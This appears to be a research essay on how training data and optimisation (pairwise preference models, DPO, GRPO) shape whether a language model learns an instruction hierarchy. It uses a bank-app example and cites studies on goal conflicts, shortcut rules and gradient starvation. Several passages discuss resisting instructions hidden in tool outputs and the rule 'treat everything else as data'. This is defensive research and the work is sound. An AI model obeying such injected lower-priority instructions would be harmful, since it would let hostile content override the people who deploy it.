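A training set can cover every pair of levels and still leave out one kind of conflict. Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to do ("summarise this paper"), and constraints, which restrict how to do it ("use exactly three bullet points"). A conflict can be between two constraints, a constraint and a goal, or two goals. Chen and colleagues found no conflicts between goals in either OpenAI's IH-Challenge or HieraSuite, a similar training set from NVIDIA.

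In each of the 9,544 training pairs, the system and user messages each tell the model to process the other. The pairs combine 99 text-processing instructions, and a short program for each instruction produced the preferred and rejected responses. Every pair also appears with the instructions swapped between the two messages, so the instruction that wins in one example loses in the other. An instruction's content therefore doesn't predict whether it should win, which rules out shortcuts such as "always convert to capitals".

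Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it on these conflicts, then tested them on four benchmarks with more realistic conflicts: IHEval, RuLES, IH-Benchmark and XIH-Bench. The tests covered six languages and included following rules, protecting information and ignoring instructions hidden in tool outputs. The main measure was the conflict resistance rate, which is a model's performance on a high-priority task when a lower-priority instruction conflicts with it, divided by its performance on the same task without the conflict.

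| Comparison | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resistance, goal conflicts vs. original model | +34.3 points | +19.4 points |
| Conflict resistance, older conflicts plus goal conflicts vs. older conflicts alone | +18.0 points | +10.5 points |
| Tasks without conflicts, goal conflicts vs. original model | +1.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Tasks without conflicts, older conflicts plus goal conflicts vs. older conflicts alone | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |

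Training on goal conflicts alone improved conflict resistance in all ten categories that Chen and colleagues measured. In one test, the high-priority task was to translate a French text that contained a question. The original Qwen model answered the question, but the trained model translated it.

The second row of the table measures the effect of adding goal conflicts, the kind missing from the older data. The older data had 6,306 conflicts from HieraSuite: 4,804 between a constraint and a goal, and 1,502 between two constraints. Adding the goal conflicts raised the total to 15,850, so the model with the mixed data also had about two and a half times as many conflicts to train on. Chen and colleagues did not test the same number of extra conflicts of the older kinds, so part of the gain may come from quantity. Quantity is a weaker explanation for the first row, because that model trained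 only on text-processing puzzles and improved on very different tasks.

These results show that the models learned something general about priority, but not that they learned a ranking. In the preferred responses, the user's instruction serves only as text to process. The data therefore fit the rule "obey the top message and treat everything else as data", but they also fit "follow whichever instruction comes first", because the system message always comes before the user message. The improvement on tool outputs does not rule this out, since a tool's output also comes after the user's request. Distinguishing order from authority would require a test in which a higher-ranking instruction comes after a lower-ranking one.

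### Rules that agree on every example

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied what happens when two rules agree on all the training data. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on documents that assign values to entities' attributes. A document might give a lamp's colour as red three times and later as blue, and then ask for its current colour. The old value always appears several times and the new one only once, so "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" both give the right answer on every document, and the training loss cannot favour either.

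To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents. They kept the first mention of the old value (red) and changed its other mentions to the new value (blue). Blue is still the most recent colour and the right answer, but red is now the rarest. The edit should shift a model towards red if it relies on rarity, and further towards blue if repetition makes it more likely to choose a value. For each model, they recorded the share of 400 documents in which the edit caused a shift towards the old value.

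They varied how often the old value appeared, from 3 to 16 times, and how far the last update was from the question. They trained three models from different random seeds in each of the 25 resulting settings. All 75 models reached an accuracy of at least 99.9%, but in 13 settings the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the three shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. A researcher who trained only the first of these models would have confidently concluded that it favours the repeated value, the opposite of what the third would have suggested. The choice of test documents contributed a standard error of only about 0.025, which is too small to explain the gap.

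The data had some influence. Averaged over seeds and distances, the share rose from 0.479 with 3 copies of the old value to 0.962 with 12, then fell to 0.879 with 16. More repetition made reliance on rarity more likely but did not determine the outcome of any one run. Doubling the length of the training schedule, with the same seed and data, also changed the share by up to 0.55.

Before they learned to look up values, some models used a cruder shortcut and copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. Every statement has four tokens, so this works whenever the last update is one particular number of statements from the question. If that number has m equally likely values, the shortcut is right 1/m of the time. In two settings with three possible distances, the models' accuracy levelled off within 2% of the predicted one-third. Some models in the experiment stayed on such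 a plateau for thousands of steps.

They then abandoned the shortcut abruptly. Between one check and the next, their accuracy on a separate test of matching values to attributes rose from near chance to above 95%. The data determined the timing of this change, which was much more consistent than the choice of replacement rule, which the data did not determine. With 3 copies of the old value, the change came after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps, depending on the seed, and with 12 or 16 copies it came after about 400.

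A model that starts with "obey A, otherwise guess" might also move on to a better rule, but training would push it to do so much less strongly. The "obey A" rule fails on 2% of the conflicts in the bank example, while the positional shortcut failed on at least two-thirds of the documents.

The conclusion can also depend on when the model is tested. In 32 of the 75 runs, the model strongly favoured repeated values when tested just before it abandoned the shortcut, although it could not yet look values up. In one run, the model still favoured repeated values for 7,000 steps after it had learned to look values up, then switched to relying on rarity. Its accuracy was 100% throughout.

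With ranked instructions, too, accuracy cannot show which rule a model has learned if the test conflicts resemble the training conflicts. And if two rules fit the data equally well, two runs on the same conflicts could produce models with different rules. Liao and Liang used small models with no pretraining, and they had no comparison group in which the two rules sometimes disagreed. A pretrained model may start out biased towards one of the rules, which could make the outcome more consistent but not necessarily correct.

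Other training data can also favour one rule, even if the two rules never conflict in that data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. The grammatical rule moves the one in the main clause, and a simpler rule moves the first one. Both rules gave the same result on every training question. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the simpler rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

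The training set also contained statements that the model only had to copy. When none of these had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, all 50 runs failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it. With a mixture, every run that settled applied one rule throughout, scoring either 0% or 100% on questions where the rules disagreed. The proportions affected which rule a run settled on. When 1% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, runs reliably settled on the simpler rule, and when 90% did, they split between the two. Some runs never settled and kept switching between rules. Every run scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

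*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports the same split across 80 seeds and finds that it depends on model size. When 90% of the data favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, so they applied the rule inconsistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0%.

These grammar experiments support one part of the overriding-rule claim, since the larger models usually followed a single rule instead of mixing two. But that rule was often the more complex one. By analogy, examples that never set B against C could still make a model more likely to learn the full ranking if they required it to keep track of who gave each instruction.

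Variety in the data also affects whether a model commits to a rule. With fewer than five sentence structures among the copied statements, Qin and colleagues' models memorised the structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably adopted a general rule. That rule could still be the wrong one: when 99% of the copied statements favoured the simpler rule, adding variety to the remaining 1% led models to commit to the simpler rule. A developer who adds many new kinds of conflict but resolves nearly all of them in favour of A might likewise strengthen "obey A".

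The more direct remedy is to include conflicts on which the candidate rules disagree. In the bank's app, A forbids something while B and C both ask for extra text, so the rule "whatever forbids something wins" fits every conflict with A. That rule gives the wrong answer when a user asks the assistant never to show reference lines, because B should win. Developers cannot think of every such rule in advance, but they can train models from several seeds and compare them on edited examples, as Liao and Liang did. If the models disagree, the training data do not determine which rule is learned.

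## How much training signal reaches a principle that always loses?

In the bank's app, the user's preference C loses to both A and B, yet the developer still wants the model to follow C when nothing opposes it. C is a *losing principle*, meaning that it loses in every conflict example where it appears, so no conflict ever rewards the model for following it. The training signal that reaches C is strong and negative early in training, and it almost disappears late in training.

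A model with three numbers is enough to show this. It is an illustration that uses standard mathematics and does not describe how a language model stores its instructions.

### One weight per principle

Give A, B and C the weights a, b and c, and let a response score the sum of the weights of the principles it follows. When A conflicts with C, one response follows A and the other follows C, so their scores differ by a − c. The chance that the model picks the response that follows A is

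P(A beats C) = σ(a − c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 1/2. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and use it to rank players from their match results. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat it as a special case of logistic regression. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, starts from this model.

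The loss on a conflict that A should win is −log σ(a − c). One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes two weights:

change in a = +η · σ(c − a)

change in c = −η · σ(c − a)

The factor σ(c − a) is the probability that the model still picks the wrong response. It shrinks as A pulls ahead:

| Gap between A and C | Factor in C's update |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.12 |
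| 5 | −0.007 |
| 10 | −0.00005 |

No lost conflict ever raises c. The only examples that can are ones that C wins, which a losing principle does not have, and uncontested ones. In an uncontested example, the model chooses between a response that follows C, with score c, and one that follows nothing, with score 0. The loss is −log σ(c), and the step is

change in c = +η · σ(−c)

When c is 0, one such example pushes C up by a factor of 0.5. About 75 lost conflicts at a gap of 5 push C down by the same amount.

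Early in training, the conflicts that a principle loses can outweigh the examples that support it. Suppose the weights of A, B and C all start at 0 and each round of training contains four examples: A against B, A against C, B against C, and C alone. In the first round, the two conflicts involving C each push its weight down by 0.5 and the example with C alone pushes it up by 0.5, so the weight falls overall. With a step size of 0.1, it drops to around −0.3 after about 20 rounds and rises back above zero after about 60. A developer who stopped after 20 rounds would have a model that avoids C, even though a quarter of its training examples taught it to follow C.

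### Where the weights end up

If the examples are consistent with a ranking, the weights never converge, because the top principle wins every comparison and raising its weight always lowers the loss further. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the same point about Bradley–Terry scores, where an undefeated item gets a score of plus infinity. By the same reasoning, an item that always loses gets a score of minus infinity unless something else keeps it finite.

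The proportions between the weights do settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a model of this kind the weights after t steps grow approximately as

weights(t) ≈ ŵ · log t

where ŵ, as in Singh's model, is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin of an example is the score of the right response minus the score of the wrong one. This is the maximum-margin solution, and neither the starting weights nor the number of copies of each example affects it.

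To find ŵ, we write each example as three numbers, the coefficients of the weights a, b and c in its margin. "A beats B" has margin a − b, so it is (1, −1, 0). "B beats C" is (0, 1, −1), and "C alone" is (0, 0, 1). We can check any proposed ŵ with a test from Soudry and colleagues' proof. Every margin must be at least 1, and ŵ must be a sum of examples whose margin is exactly 1, each multiplied by a nonnegative number.

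| Training examples | Limit (A, B, C) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, and C alone | (3, 2, 1) | 3 × (1, −1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1, −1) + 6 × (0, 0, 1) |
| All three pairs | (1, 0, −1) | 1 × (1, −1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) |
| A against B, A against C, and C alone | (2, 0, 1) | 2 × (1, 0, −1) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) |
| A against B, A against C | (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) | ⅓ × (1, −1, 0) + ⅓ × (1, 0, −1) |

If the training data includes every pair of principles and some examples where no other principle conflicts with C, the model orders the principles correctly and follows C when it applies alone, because c is positive.

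Without the uncontested examples, the weights are still in the correct order, but c is negative, so the model avoids C even when no other principle opposes it. This happens because conflicts determine only the differences between weights. Each conflict raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the total stays constant and c falls as the weights of the principles above C rise.

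If the training set has uncontested examples of C but no conflicts between B and C, the model puts C above B. C's weight has to be positive, and A's has to be higher than C's. That already makes A's weight high enough to beat B, so B's weight stays near zero while C's keeps growing. A developer could produce this reversal by adding ordinary user requests to a set of safety conflicts and leaving out their own format rule. Adding uncontested examples of B would only make B's weight equal to C's, with weights of (2, 1, 1) for A, B and C.

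When the set contains only conflicts with A, the lower principles, B and C, both end up negative. This is the closest the model comes to "obey A and ignore the rest", but it goes further than that rule because the model ranks following nothing above following B or C.

The starting weights don't affect the limit, but they matter for a long time before it. Suppose the model already follows instructions, starting at (5, 5, 5), and trains on all three pairs with no uncontested examples. With a step size of 0.1, C's weight drops from 5 to 4 in about 16 rounds but takes about 1,470 rounds to reach zero, where the model no longer prefers to follow C. This slow decline supports the milder version of the overriding rule, "obey A and otherwise behave as before".

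A single weight also overstates the risk to C. A language model can treat the same instruction differently in different contexts, so it could learn to drop C in conflicts without learning to avoid it elsewhere, if its handling of C in the two kinds of prompt depends on few of the same parameters.

### When lower principles add up

The limit (3, 2, 1) gets every pair right, but it is a weighted compromise, not a full ranking. Following both B and C scores 3, the same as following only A, so protecting the PIN and printing it would score equally when the reference line and the user's question both contain it.

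Training on conflicts in which A opposes B and C together removes the tie. The new example is (1, −1, −1), and the limit becomes (4, 2, 1). Each weight now has to exceed the sum of all those below it, so with more principles, the weights keep doubling at each level. Twelve principles in simple pairwise order need a top weight of 12, while a strict ranking of them needs 2,048. A model that has to express priority by adding scores therefore needs very large weights to rank many principles strictly. A network that checks principles one at a time, from the top down, would not need such large weights, but it would have to learn that procedure.

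### Lopsided data slow the ranking down

The number of copies of each example does not affect the limit, which counts against the overriding-rule claim. Even if 96% of the conflicts involve A and only 4% set B against C, the final order is still correct. Any training method that eventually gets all three pairs right must rank A above B and B above C, whatever the proportions.

Imbalance does affect how quickly the leads grow. According to Soudry and colleagues' analysis, if A meets B in 48% of the conflicts and B meets C in 4%, then late in training A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C by a constant log(48/4), or about 2.5. Both leads keep growing, but B's lead over C takes about twelve times as many steps to reach any given size. The weights also approach their final proportions very slowly. After t steps, their error shrinks as 1/log t while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so the loss can be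 close to zero long before the proportions are right.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows why the early imbalance lasts. In the data it studies, one feature always gives the right label and a second, such as an image's background, usually agrees with it. At first the loss is about the same on every example, so the majority, where the two features agree, dominate the updates and the network learns to rely on the background. Later updates could correct this, but by then the gradients are so small that the correction takes exponentially long.

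To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the cue. This result held for a simple network trained on handwritten digits and a deeper one trained on photographs.

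In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) studied the reverse problem, whether giving extra weight to one kind of example has a lasting effect. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made the loss count one class up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded once the networks could classify all the training examples. For most of the weights they tried, the final result was indistinguishable from that of unweighted training. The same held when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, but its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, and developers normally fine-tune BERT for only 3 or 4.

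Fine-tuning on conflicts is usually short too, so most of it happens while proportions still matter, and giving rare conflicts more weight should help. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class did change the final network, and that giving the remaining ones more weight did not repair the damage. A developer with only a few conflicts between B and C would probably gain more from writing new ones than from giving the existing ones more weight.

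There are two conditions under which lopsided data can do permanent harm. One is a penalty on large weights, which most training runs include in some form. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the effect of the proportions, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in a later set of experiments. In the three-weight model, suppose that the training program adds 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. The weights then stop at finite values:

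| Conflicts in the training set | A chosen over B | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each pair | 76% | 76% |
| 48% A–B, 48% A–C, 4% B–C | 86% | 56% |

Further training would not raise the 56%, because widening the gap between B and C would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the loss on the few examples that need the gap.

The other condition is spare capacity, which the three-weight model lacks. Spare capacity lets a network follow a shortcut and memorise the exceptions, as some of Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights a classifier needs grow with the number of different examples it must fit, so memorising a small minority needs only small weights. When those weights are small enough, even the maximum-margin solution relies on the shortcut, which here would be "obey A".

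So in this model, imbalance alone does not make training collapse into one rule. Collapse also requires missing examples, too little training, or a weight penalty or simplicity bias that favors alternatives to a ranking.

Soudry and colleagues proved the maximum-margin result for plain gradient descent and extended it to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. They also showed an example in which Adam converged to a different solution. Such a difference would not change the order of the principles where the data fully determine it, but it could change where B ranks when no training example compares it with C.

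### Gradient starvation

The shrinking updates in this model resemble gradient starvation, a term that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When one feature already gives the right answer, the remaining error is small, so the other features receive little gradient.

They analysed a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes. Every example of the first class has a common feature, and a fraction λ of them also has a rare one. Neither appears in the second class, so each alone is proof that an input belongs to the first. Training stops when the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the right answer on every example of the class. At that point, its confidence on an input with only the rare feature is at most

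1 / (1 + e^(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If the rare feature appears in 10% of the examples and the network's confidence on its training examples is 99.99%, this comes to 72%. If the feature appears in only 1% of them, this falls to 52%, barely above chance. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the network's hidden units already separate the two classes at the start of training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The network classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing. Brightness was both the most common feature and a very simple one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity bias.

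In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the term precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. They also illustrated it with points forming two interlocking crescents, which the network normally separated with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

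Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large parameters, so that no feature can make the network so confident that little error remains. They tested it on two tasks with misleading cues:

| Task | Measure | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and rarely did in testing | Test accuracy | 23.7% | 68.4% |
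| Telling blond from dark hair, when blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs | Accuracy on the worst-scoring group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

On the digits, random label errors capped accuracy at 75%. The researchers used the test data to choose the method's settings, which inflates that result. On the photographs, average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. They also note that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is the right one, because a network that ignores the others is less likely to overfit.

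Some researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy tokens take up most of the gradient before the model has learned the rare ones that carry the meaning. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why transformers learn grammar before meaning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" for a different problem in reinforcement learning, where the model learns nothing from a prompt because all the responses sampled for it receive the same reward.

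### Redundant principles and losing principles

Gradient starvation describes features that agree with the dominant one. A losing principle disagrees with it, so the theory does not carry over directly.

Suppose the operator of the bank's app adds a principle D: never print a card number. In training, D comes up only when a customer asks for a card number and a PIN together, and the model should withhold both. A also comes up without D, when a customer asks only for the PIN. D is *redundant*, because A alone already favours the right response in every example where D applies. That response scores a + d, the wrong one scores 0, and the update is

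change in d = +η · σ(−(a + d))

This update is never negative. If A already has a weight of 5 while D is at 0, its factor is 0.007, the same size as for a losing principle at a gap of 5 but with the opposite sign:

| Type of principle | Factor when all weights are 0 | Factor when A is at 5 and the principle is at 0 | Behaviour when the principle later stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (D) | +0.5 | +0.007 | Little better than chance |
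| Losing (C), with no uncontested examples | −0.5 | −0.007 | Worse than chance |

The maximum-margin limit for A and D is (1, 0). D's weight keeps rising, but so slowly that its share of the total tends to zero. A model trained this way would have only a weak tendency to withhold a card number when a customer asks for nothing else. By contrast, training first lowers C's weight, then barely changes it once A's weight is much larger. If C's weight starts at zero, it falls below zero and stays there.

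This difference affects how a developer interprets test results. If a model trained from scratch follows a principle half the time when no other principle conflicts with it, training has taught the model little about that principle, whereas a rate much lower than half means the model has learned to avoid it. A model that already followed instructions would start far above both levels, so it is more useful to compare it with its own behaviour before conflict training.

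Training on examples in which the principle applies and A does not fixes both problems. A losing principle recovers quickly this way, because an uncontested example raises its weight most when the weight is lowest. In the three-weight model with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 375 lost conflicts to push C from 0 down to −3, but only about 40 uncontested examples to bring it back to 0 if no further conflicts intervene. Spectral decoupling would help less. It would stop C's decline by capping the gap between A and C, but it would not train the model to follow C.

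### What changes in preference training

DPO uses the logistic form of the three-weight model, but its factor depends on how much the gap between the preferred and rejected responses has changed since training began, not on how large it is. At the start the gap hasn't changed, so every pair has a factor of 0.5, even if the model already resolves that conflict correctly. If a model begins with A far above C, that lead doesn't weaken the first DPO updates, which push down the response that follows C.

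Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, worked out how much the first update affects each of several behaviours that a model learns together. They represent each behaviour by a vector from the average internal representation of its negative examples to that of its positive ones. The first update points along the average of these vectors, and its effect on each behaviour is proportional to the dot product of that behaviour's vector with the average. The model therefore learns a behaviour quickly if the behaviour's positive and negative examples are far apart, or if its vector points the same way as the others'.

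Im and Li tested this by training Llama-2-7B, an open language model, to say whether it would make statements that express different personality traits and opinions. When they trained pairs of behaviours together, the loss fell faster on the behaviour to which the formula gave higher priority, and the difference was larger when the priorities were further apart. The behaviours did not contradict each other, so these experiments show that behaviours compete for the update, but not what happens to one that loses a conflict.

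Applied to the weight model, the formula does cover a loser. With 48% of the conflicts between A and B, 48% between A and C, and 4% between B and C, the average of the examples is (0.96, −0.44, −0.52). Its dot products with the four kinds of example are:

| Example | Effect of the first update |
|---|---|
| A beats C | +1.48 |
| A beats B | +1.40 |
| B beats C | +0.08 |
| C alone | −0.52 |

The first update improves the model's handling of conflicts with A about 18 times as much as its handling of the conflict between B and C, although conflicts with A are only 12 times as common. It also makes the model worse at following C when C stands alone.

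DPO also has a version of the missing-level problem. Its pairs determine how much more likely the preferred response should be than the rejected one, but not how likely either should be. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the preferred response can itself lose probability to a response outside the pair. This can continue throughout training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pulls a preferred response back towards its original probability as it falls, cut that figure to 4.21%.

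## What do pass-or-fail rewards add to the problem?

Every supervised or preference update in the previous section includes a response that follows the right principle. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce that response itself. The model may almost never follow a losing principle, in which case a reward of 1 or 0 gives training very little to reinforce.

### How group-based training scores a response

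A widely used method for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a grader gives each one a score r. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage is Ψ in Lambert's formula, so training favours responses that score above the group average. Older methods train a second model to estimate the score a response should get. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that model.

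Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write the advantages out for pass-or-fail rewards, where they depend only on q, the share of the group that passes:

passing response: +√((1 − q)/q)

failing response: −√(q/(1 − q))

If four of eight responses pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. A rare success therefore has a large effect on training when it occurs, and the difficulty is getting one at all.

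### Groups that teach nothing

When all the responses in a group get the same score, each score equals the average. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to 0. Such a *uniform group* leaves the model unchanged, whether the responses all passed or all failed.

Suppose that the model passes on a given prompt with probability p and that its responses are independent. All G of them pass with probability p × p × … × p, or p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Only one of these can happen, so the probabilities add:

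P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

In the bank's app example, the model is trained with groups of eight attempts. On 5% of the training prompts, nothing conflicts with C (the user's preference), so C should decide how the reply opens. But earlier training has made the model so unlikely to follow C that it does so in only 1% of its attempts on these prompts. On all other prompts, the model passes 98% of the time.

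| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Pass rate | Groups that are not uniform | As a share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C should decide | 5% | 1% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| All others | 95% | 98% | 14.9% | 14% |

Out of 10,000 groups, the model learns something about C from about 39 and something about the other principles from about 1,420. It learns nothing from the rest. C accounts for 5% of the prompts but less than 3% of the groups that change the model.

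This result depends heavily on the model following C in only 1% of its attempts. If it still followed C in 60% of them, 98% of C's groups would contain both passes and failures, and training could learn from those groups. A model that already follows instructions well will usually start in that position. The problem arises later, if other training has suppressed C before anyone rewards the model for following it.

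Real training runs can have far more uniform groups than the average pass rate suggests. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school arithmetic with groups of four. Of the 800 groups they logged from one run, 69% were uniform, most of them because every answer was wrong. If the model had passed every problem about 25% of the time, only 32% of groups would have been uniform. But it nearly always failed on some problems and nearly always succeeded on others, and both kinds produce uniform groups.

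Standard training raised the model's accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. The researchers then replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a pass always counts as +1 and a failure as −1. With this change, groups in which every response passes or every response fails also change the model, and accuracy reached 73.8%. Increasing the group size from four responses to eight also solved most of the problem, with standard training reaching 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%.

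These were arithmetic problems, not conflicts between principles, and the fixed reference did not always help. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the models trained with groups of eight scored 29.3% with the fixed reference and 32.3% without it. The fixed reference also did not improve a smaller model that started at 17.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a success rate near zero on most problems, and a losing principle also has a success rate near zero.

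### How training favours what already succeeds

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, explain why a low success rate is so much more damaging in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Let u be the probability that the model gives the right response. In their model, the strength of the training signal is

supervised training: 1 − u

reinforcement learning: u(1 − u)

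Supervised training shows the model the right response every time. In reinforcement learning, the right response appears in only a fraction u of the samples, which introduces the extra factor of u. Both expressions are small when the model is nearly always right, but only the reinforcement learning expression is also small when the model is nearly always wrong.

The supervised expression is the same as the factor for an uncontested example in the three-weight model, so we can use that model to see how the difference affects C. The last column below gives the average push on C's weight over all the groups of eight that GRPO could draw.

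| How often the model follows C | Supervised | Basic reinforcement learning | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With pass-or-fail rewards, a losing principle no longer recovers quickly from uncontested examples, as it does in supervised training. With a step size of 0.1, raising C from 1% to 50% takes about 56 supervised examples but about 1,080 sampled responses in basic reinforcement learning. A fixed reference hardly helps, because its average push is 0.02 when C is at 1%.

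With the bank example's mix of prompts, the 5% on which C should decide would supply about 72% of the total push in supervised training but less than 3% under GRPO.

So far, C merely fails to improve. Schaul and colleagues also show how it can get worse. Their example has two situations, each with its own right action, and one of the network's parameters makes the same action more likely in both. Learning the right action for one situation therefore makes a mistake in the other more likely. If x and y are the success rates in the two situations, y falls whenever

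2y(1 − y) < x(1 − x)

The researchers call this winner-take-all learning. If y is 1%, it falls whenever x is between about 2% and 98%. Once the network has mastered the first situation, it starts to improve on the second, but very slowly, and overall performance plateaus in the meantime. With eight situations instead of two, a typical run went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

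Winner-take-all learning happens only when the situations compete for shared parameters and the model learns from its own responses. The problem disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own parameters or trained the network on the right actions directly. Even when both conditions hold, the network eventually learns to handle every situation. Winner-take-all learning is therefore a reason to expect one dominant rule partway through training, and a developer who stops at a plateau would be left with that rule.

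Language models show a similar pattern on mathematics problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems that it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones. The easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but progress soon levelled off, and the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when trained on them alone. Easier problems with a 60% success rate interfered more than those with a 30% rate. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem interfered less, but training was still slower than on the hard problem alone.

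Training can also erode abilities the model already had. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), pass-or-fail training on about 40,000 mathematics problems steadily raised models' accuracy on a single attempt. But after about 300 steps, the share of problems they could solve in 256 attempts had dropped below its starting level. The researchers tracked correct solutions the original model had written and found that updates on other problems increasingly made those solutions less likely. To prevent this, they trained only on problems with a low success rate and added a penalty for moving away from what the model could already do.

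Concentrating training on a model's weak areas can make it worse at what it already does well, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They sorted mathematics problems by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different subsets. Training on the easy problems lowered the share of test problems the model could solve in 128 attempts by 1.8 to 4.7 points on three test sets. Training on the hard ones raised it slightly on two sets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the third. When the researchers extended the hard training from 512 steps to 2,048, the model solved more and more problems that it couldn't solve before but forgot how to solve easier ones. A developer who tried to restore C by training only on C's prompts might weaken A in the same way.

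The same paper compared public models and found that reinforcement learning had changed their internal representations much less than supervised fine-tuning had, although the models also differed in their training data. If that holds for training on conflicts, reinforcement learning will mostly reuse concepts that the model already has. It would then be a poor way to teach a model to track authority if the model did not already do so, and "obey A and otherwise behave as before" would be a likely result.

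These experiments show what happens to behaviour that the model rarely produces, but they may overstate how hard it is to bring back a losing principle. The model fails a hard mathematics problem because it cannot find the answer, whereas it could easily follow a losing principle, such as repeating the user's question, but doesn't.

### One verdict for many requirements

A response often has to meet several requirements, and a pass-or-fail grader may combine them into one verdict. Suppose a prompt has three compatible instructions, which the model follows 98%, 50% and 1% of the time, independently. If a response passes only when it follows all three, it passes about 0.5% of the time, and in 96% of groups of eight, every response gets the same verdict. If a grader scored the second instruction separately, more than 99% of groups would contain both passes and failures on it. The combined verdict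 gives training almost no information about the second instruction because the model almost never follows the third.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) shows how extreme this can become. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about heart problems. Each question came with a list of criteria worth positive or negative points, such as "mentions calling emergency services", and a larger model judged each criterion separately. The researchers saved 1,000 groups of six responses from the model and calculated the reward each response would have earned under different schemes.

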